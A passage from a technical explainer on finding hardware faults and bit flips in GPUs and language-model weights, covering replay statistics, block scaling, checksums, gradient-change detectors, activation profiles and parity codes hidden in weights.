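| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 0.000001% | About 300 million |

How long this takes depends on what counts as a replay. If each replay were a whole ten-second training step, 300 million of them would take 95 years, so the lowest rate must refer to something much shorter, such as a single operation. At one millisecond each, 300 million operations would take about three and a half days. The healthy machine needs to compute the correct hash only once, because its result is the same every time, and the suspect GPU can do the repeated runs alone.

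The same uncertainty affects other published rates. Lei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the faulty multiplication they ran 920,000 times. If that were the rate per multiplication, they would almost certainly have seen no errors, but they saw at least three. It is more likely the rate per number in the result.

A fault this rare can still matter in a training job that lasts for months. A GPU that runs 1,000 vulnerable operations per second, each with a one-in-100-million chance of error, would make an error about once every 28 hours.

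By the same formula, replaying 100 training steps gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault only if the fault occurs in at least 3% of steps. If it occurs in 1% of steps, the chance is 63%. SDCHunter's first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, so it can easily miss a rare fault. This may be one reason offline tests with real workloads are still useful. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied in detail, 10 came from such tests and 13 from problems in live training.

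Finding the defective GPU without comparing internal values would take far more computing. The researchers estimated how much they would need if they reran a job until the loss curve visibly changed. For a fault that changes the curve in 0.1% of steps, the search would take 29% as much computing as the entire training run. For one that changes it in 0.01% of steps, the search would take nearly three times as much as the training run.

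These figures assume that every replay has the same chance of going wrong, but the bursts that Ma and colleagues observed show that this often isn't true. In one experiment, Machine 13 ran for about 450 training steps without an error before it began to drift. The GPU with a memory fault, which passed every test after a reboot, could have completed any number of replays that day without an error. Replays in a single session may all run at the same temperature and load, so 300 clean ones don't rule out a 1% fault that appears only under other conditions. It is better to spread the replays over several days and keep the GPU as busy as it was during training. Saving the original checkpoint and data allows the test to be repeated if the machine comes under suspicion again.

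## What can be done without a clean copy

Sometimes no clean copy is available. A small device may have room for only one model, or someone may have updated the weights in place without keeping an earlier version.

Without a clean copy, an engineer can still record the suspect model's activations, but can't tell whether an unusual one is wrong. A huge entry in a hidden state may come from a flipped exponent bit, or it may be one of the massive activations that some healthy models depend on. The engineer also can't find where the hidden states first diverge from those of a clean run, because there is no clean run to compare them with.

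Several other checks can detect faults without a clean copy. Each relies on a different assumption about uncorrupted models or correct arithmetic, so each finds only some faults.

| Method | What someone must prepare while the model is clean | Weight faults | Compute faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling each block | Nothing | Severe ones only | No |
| Running the same work twice | Nothing | No | Only if the second run doesn't repeat the error |
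| Checksums for matrix multiplication | Nothing | No | Errors in the multiplication that exceed rounding |
| Watching the size of training updates | The usual change in update size | No | Errors that make an update much larger |
| Activation profiles | Statistics for each layer and a trained detector | If they shift the statistics | If they shift the statistics |
| Embedded parity codes | Parity bits inside the weights | Yes, in the protected bits | No |

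### Turning each block up and down

BitFlipScope has a second version for a corrupted model on its own. It changes how much each block contributes and measures the effect on the loss. If Fᵢ(hᵢ) is everything that block i adds to the hidden state, the scaled block computes

> hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + α·Fᵢ(hᵢ)

The normal value of α is 1. BitFlipScope tries eight other values from 0.6 to 1.4, one block at a time, and measures the loss on 256 MMLU questions. In tests by Karamat and colleagues, the loss rose sharply when they increased α for the corrupted block and fell when they decreased it. Scaling a healthy block had much less effect.

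The method adds up the sizes of the eight loss changes to give each block a score, then compares that score with those of the other blocks:

> score = Σ |loss at α − loss at 1|
>
> z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. With a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a block with a score of 8 has a z of about 8. If the highest z is above 6, BitFlipScope flags the block with that z, silences it by setting α to 0, and starts again. It stops when no block has a z above 6.

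With 28 blocks, each round takes 224 passes over the questions, plus one for the unscaled loss. Karamat and colleagues found that 64 questions were enough to rank the corrupted block first. They also suggest using only two values of α, which would reduce the 224 passes to 56.

The method was tested on single bit flips in blocks 3, 5, 9 and 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and blocks 3, 9, 15 and 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and it found the right block in all eight cases. For two pairs of faults in the smaller model, it also found the second faulty block after silencing the first.

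Silencing the block repaired much of the damage. The flip had cut the 3B model's accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%, and silencing the block brought it back up to 51%. The 8B model went from 69% to 3.9% and then back up to 56%.

If all the damage is in one block, the score after silencing that block doesn't depend on how bad the fault was, because the result is the same network as a clean model with that block silenced. So 51% is what Llama 3.2 3B scores with one block missing. Silencing the block helps when the fault has ruined the model, but if a bit flip had lowered the score by only two points, silencing the block would lower it by another eight. Llama 3.2 3B also depends on its massive activations, so silencing an early block that creates them could do as much harm as the fault.

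### Why a high score may not mean a fault

Even in a healthy model, some blocks matter more than others. The z-score formula can't change the ranking of the blocks, because it subtracts the same median from every score and divides by the same MAD. It therefore doesn't remove differences due to depth, as Karamat and colleagues write that it does, and a healthy block that the model depends on heavily could outrank a slightly damaged one. It would be better to compare each block with its own score from when the model was clean. That takes only 28 stored numbers, but someone has to measure them before the fault.

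The score also leaves out the sign of the loss change, which is a useful clue. Suppose setting α to 0.6 for a corrupted block changes the loss by −1.5 and setting it to 1.4 changes the loss by +1.5, while for an important healthy block both settings change the loss by +1.5. Both blocks score 3, although only reducing α for the corrupted block improved the model.

These tests used the same kind of severe, deliberately chosen flips as the tests with a clean copy. A mild fault would be much harder to find, because scaling down a block also reduces its useful contribution. If a flip raises the loss by 0.001, reducing the flip's effect can lower the loss by only about that much, while losing 40% of the block's normal contribution may change the loss far more.

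The method also needs questions with known answers, because it calculates the loss from the probability of the correct answer. This is a smaller problem, since the next word in ordinary text can serve as the known answer, though the published tests used only MMLU.

The choice of threshold is less clear. The researchers use 6 for corrupted models, but report that no block of a clean 3B model exceeded 3, a result that supports either threshold. The paper gives the number of clean runs only as "N", so the reported false-alarm rate of 0% is hard to interpret.

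### Running the same work twice

The simplest check for compute faults is to repeat a computation on the same machine. If the software is deterministic and the two results differ, the hardware made an error in at least one run. A third run will usually show which run was wrong.

This can't reveal a corrupted weight, because both runs read the same one. It also misses a stuck circuit that makes the same error both times. Suppose a defect affects a fraction p of all runs and always produces the same wrong value. If the first run was wrong, the chance that the second one reveals the error is

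> 1 − p

Repeating a run exposes an error in the first run if the second is correct. The chance of that is zero for a permanent fault that affects every run, and 99.9% for a fault that affects one run in 1,000. Rare faults are therefore the easiest to catch this way, although they take the longest to find by replaying old work, because a replay has to continue until the error happens again. But errors often come in bursts, so the chance may be lower when the second run comes straight after the first.

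Repeating the computation on different circuits may help detect corruption. In the matrix multiplication that Lei and colleagues examined, every wrong entry came from one execution unit. If the engineer shifts the rows of the input so that other units compute them, the error should move to different entries. With a suitable kernel, the terms of each sum are still added in the same order, so healthy hardware would give the same bits.

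Repeating every training step to check for errors doubles the computing time. Repeating one step in 100 adds only 1%, but misses 99% of the errors that happen only once.

A less compute-intensive option is to repeat only the steps that look suspicious. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) simulated intermittent faults by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did far more harm than faults in the forward pass.

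Their detector watches how much each training step changes the weights. For every group of weights, it calculates the root mean square of the changes, and Rₜ is the largest of these values at step t. It raises an alarm if

> |Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔGₜ)

Here μ is the average change in R during the first part of training, and ΔGₜ is the rise in the size of the whole gradient since the previous step. The sensitivity setting α is unrelated to the α in BitFlipScope. At the chosen value of 0.05, R must jump by more than 20 times its usual change when the gradient rises by 1, but a rise of 100 lowers this threshold to twice the usual change.

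The detector also flags any step whose gradient is infinite or NaN. Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks large gradients by dividing them by their size, can hide an infinite gradient. Dividing by infinity sets every gradient to zero, so the optimizer gets no new information from that step and keeps moving in its old direction.

After an alarm, the program repeats the step. The test used faults that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps.

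| Training run | 60M parameters | 350M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| With faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| With faults, repeating flagged steps | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The detector removed almost all of this setback and added about 1% to the running time. It raised no false alarms in the runs without faults.

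Altenbernd and colleagues switched the faults off when they repeated a step, so the second attempt was always correct, as if it had run on a healthy GPU. The experiment shows that the detector can find harmful updates, but not that a defective GPU can correct an error by repeating the step.

The detector would also miss smaller errors. On the 15 defective machines studied by Ma and colleagues, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient. In Altenbernd and colleagues' small model, where the gradient size was normally about 2, an error that large could raise it by only about 0.1. R would then have to jump by more than 60 times its usual change to trigger an alarm. Altenbernd and colleagues accept this because they want to ignore harmless errors, but it means the method can't be used to certify a GPU as healthy.

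### Checking a multiplication with row totals

Checksums can test a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. The technique is called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Suppose a GPU multiplies two small matrices:

> A = [1 2; 3 4]
>
> B = [5 6; 7 8]
>
> C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. There is another way to get these totals, which is to add up the rows of B first, giving 11 and 15, and then multiply A by the result:

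> 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
>
> 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second row of C adds up to 101 instead of the expected 93. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this check takes less than a thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

A second set of totals can show which column is wrong. The program multiplies the first column by 1, the second by 2 and so on before adding. The second row of C should then give 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but it gives 159. Dividing this difference of 16 by the earlier difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. This works only if the row contains a single error.

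The check misses errors that cancel within a row. It also misses corrupted weights, because both calculations use the same wrong weight. Softmax and other nonlinear operations need separate protection.

In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues therefore raised an alarm only if

> ‖Cw − A(Bw)‖∞ > k·u·‖A‖∞·‖B‖∞

Here w is a column of ones, so the left side is the largest mismatch in any row. The norm ‖A‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, k is the number of products in each sum, and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The proof of this limit requires k·u to be at most 0.01. When k is 4,096, k·u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit precision, 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16, so only the 32-bit format meets this requirement.

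### The test on defective machines

Ma and colleagues added this check to every linear layer of an eight-block model and trained the model in 32-bit precision on their defective machines. The check raised frequent alarms on Machine 14 but few or none on the others. In bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

They suggest three reasons for the missed faults. The errors may have been too small to exceed the rounding limit. The extra work may have left the accelerators less busy, which seems to make some defects appear less often. Or the errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

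A calculation supports the first explanation. If A and B are 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of random numbers between −1 and 1, a typical entry of their product is about 21. The limit in 32-bit precision is about 2,000, so a single wrong entry would have to be off by nearly 100 times its normal size to exceed the limit.

Most of the defective GPUs listed by Zheng and colleagues first failed in other operations, which also fits the third explanation. The number format may have mattered too, because Ma and colleagues had measured the machines' errors in bfloat16, and 32-bit arithmetic may use different circuits. Some machines may therefore have made no errors during the checksum test, so the result doesn't give a detection rate.

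The false alarms in bfloat16 probably came from a threshold meant for 32-bit numbers. Using the correct value of u would have stopped them, but it would also have raised the limit to 32 times ‖A‖∞·‖B‖∞. Neither Cw nor A(Bw) can be much larger than ‖A‖∞·‖B‖∞, so the check would have detected almost nothing.

### Checksums for 16-bit arithmetic

Two papers from 2026 offer better thresholds for low-precision formats. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured the rounding noise directly by running 20,000 clean bfloat16 multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and recording the mismatch in every row, about 80 million in all. It divided each mismatch by the total the row would have if all the numbers were positive. From the largest ratios, it estimated a threshold of 0.0000031, which should give one false alarm per million multiplications.

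For the random matrices Khosla used, a single entry has to be wrong by about 13 before the check detects it. That is far stricter than the limit of 2,000 in the example above, but still more than half the size of a typical entry. The check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent bits of the output, short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of the 600 cases with flips in the lowest three mantissa bits, which change a number by about 3% at most.

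*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates a threshold for each matrix multiplication from the average, smallest and largest values in the rows of the two matrices. In the paper's tests, the method raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 results. The check slowed multiplication on Ascend processors by 12% on average, much more than expected from the operation count.

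They also found that checking the totals before rounding can reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking afterwards, because GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. Checking before rounding requires a modified kernel. Their measurements for 8-bit floating-point inputs match those for float16, because both cases use the same formats for the additions and the output.

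Checksums work best with 8-bit integer weights and activations. Integer addition has no rounding, so any difference between the two totals is an error.

Both papers tested deliberate bit flips, not defective hardware. The results from Ma and colleagues are still a reason for caution, and the team concludes that recomputing the work may be the most reliable check. They suggest adding a spare replica that repeats the work of a different regular replica at each step. With 64 regular replicas, the spare would check each one once every 64 steps.

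### Small references prepared in advance

The remaining methods don't need a clean copy when the fault occurs, but they do need a small reference prepared while the model is still clean.

A checksum can also detect a weight that changes later if part of it is calculated from the clean weights and stored. In a layer that multiplies activations A by weights B, that part is the row totals Bw, which depend only on the weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this means storing only 4,096 numbers. The change still has to affect the output by more than the rounding noise.

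Another option is to store statistics about the weights. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) stores the mean, standard deviation, quartiles and pattern of zeros for the weights of each layer in an image classifier, using less than 1 KB per layer. It tests fault rates from 10% to 50%, far more damage than a few bit flips would cause. In the down projection of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 25 million weights, changing one 8-bit weight by 128 steps moves the mean by only about 0.000005 steps. A digest of the weights would detect that change and takes less space than the statistics.

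Statistics are more useful for activations, where one wrong weight can have a larger effect. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) propose a hardware monitor that records the mean, variance, share of near-zero values and other statistics of each layer's activations. A detector compares these with a stored profile of the healthy model. If the detector raises an alarm, the system looks for the layers whose statistics have changed most and resets their most extreme weights to each layer's clean average.

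In software simulations, the detector was up to 98% accurate on image models and 74% to 95% accurate on language models. The repair restored almost all of the image models' accuracy but only part of the language models'. The detector was trained on examples of clean and attacked models, so it may do worse on kinds of faults that weren't in those examples.

A profile is also reliable only when new inputs resemble those used to make it. A profile made from ordinary prose may flag computer code as a fault. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when faults are rare. If 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm and one run in 10,000 is corrupted, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Waiting for a second alarm would help, but it again risks dismissing a brief compute fault.

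### Parity codes hidden in the weights

Parity codes can restore the original values without a clean copy. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the code inside the model itself, so it takes no extra memory. The method first flips bits in each layer to find the most sensitive layers. In those layers, the version for language models takes the top four bits of 12 weights at a time and computes 88 parity bits from these 48 bits. It then stores the parity bits in the low-order bits of weights in less sensitive layers, in a pattern that depends on a secret key.

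When the program loads the weights, it uses the parity bits to repair the top bits. It can correct up to 12 errors in each group. Each group has only 12 sign bits, so even an attacker who flips all of them can't exceed this limit.

SANAI was tested with extreme amounts of damage. With 6% of the bits in the protected layers flipped at random, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 10.4 to 10.7, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 62.4% to 58.1%. SANAI also fully restored the clean accuracy of three language models attacked with GenBFA, the method Karamat and colleagues used to choose their flips.

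The main limitation is space. Each protected weight needs 88/12, or about 7.3 parity bits. If the code protects 40% of the weights, as in the language-model tests with random flips, the other 60% have to hold

> 0.4 × 7.3 / 0.6 ≈ 4.9 bits each

Using five bits of an 8-bit weight for parity leaves three for its value, so the model should behave as if those weights had been compressed to about three bits. The researchers report that adding the parity didn't reduce accuracy on small image-classification tasks. For language models, a direct comparison with the original weights would be more convincing. Models with 4-bit weights don't have enough room for the code.

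The main experiments also assumed that the layers holding the parity bits stayed clean. When errors hit those layers too, the accuracy of a small image classifier with 12% of its bits flipped fell from about 93% to 89%.

Even when the code works, it protects only the top bits of the chosen weights. Whoever prepares it could also store a digest of every matrix, which would detect changes to any other bits but not repair them.
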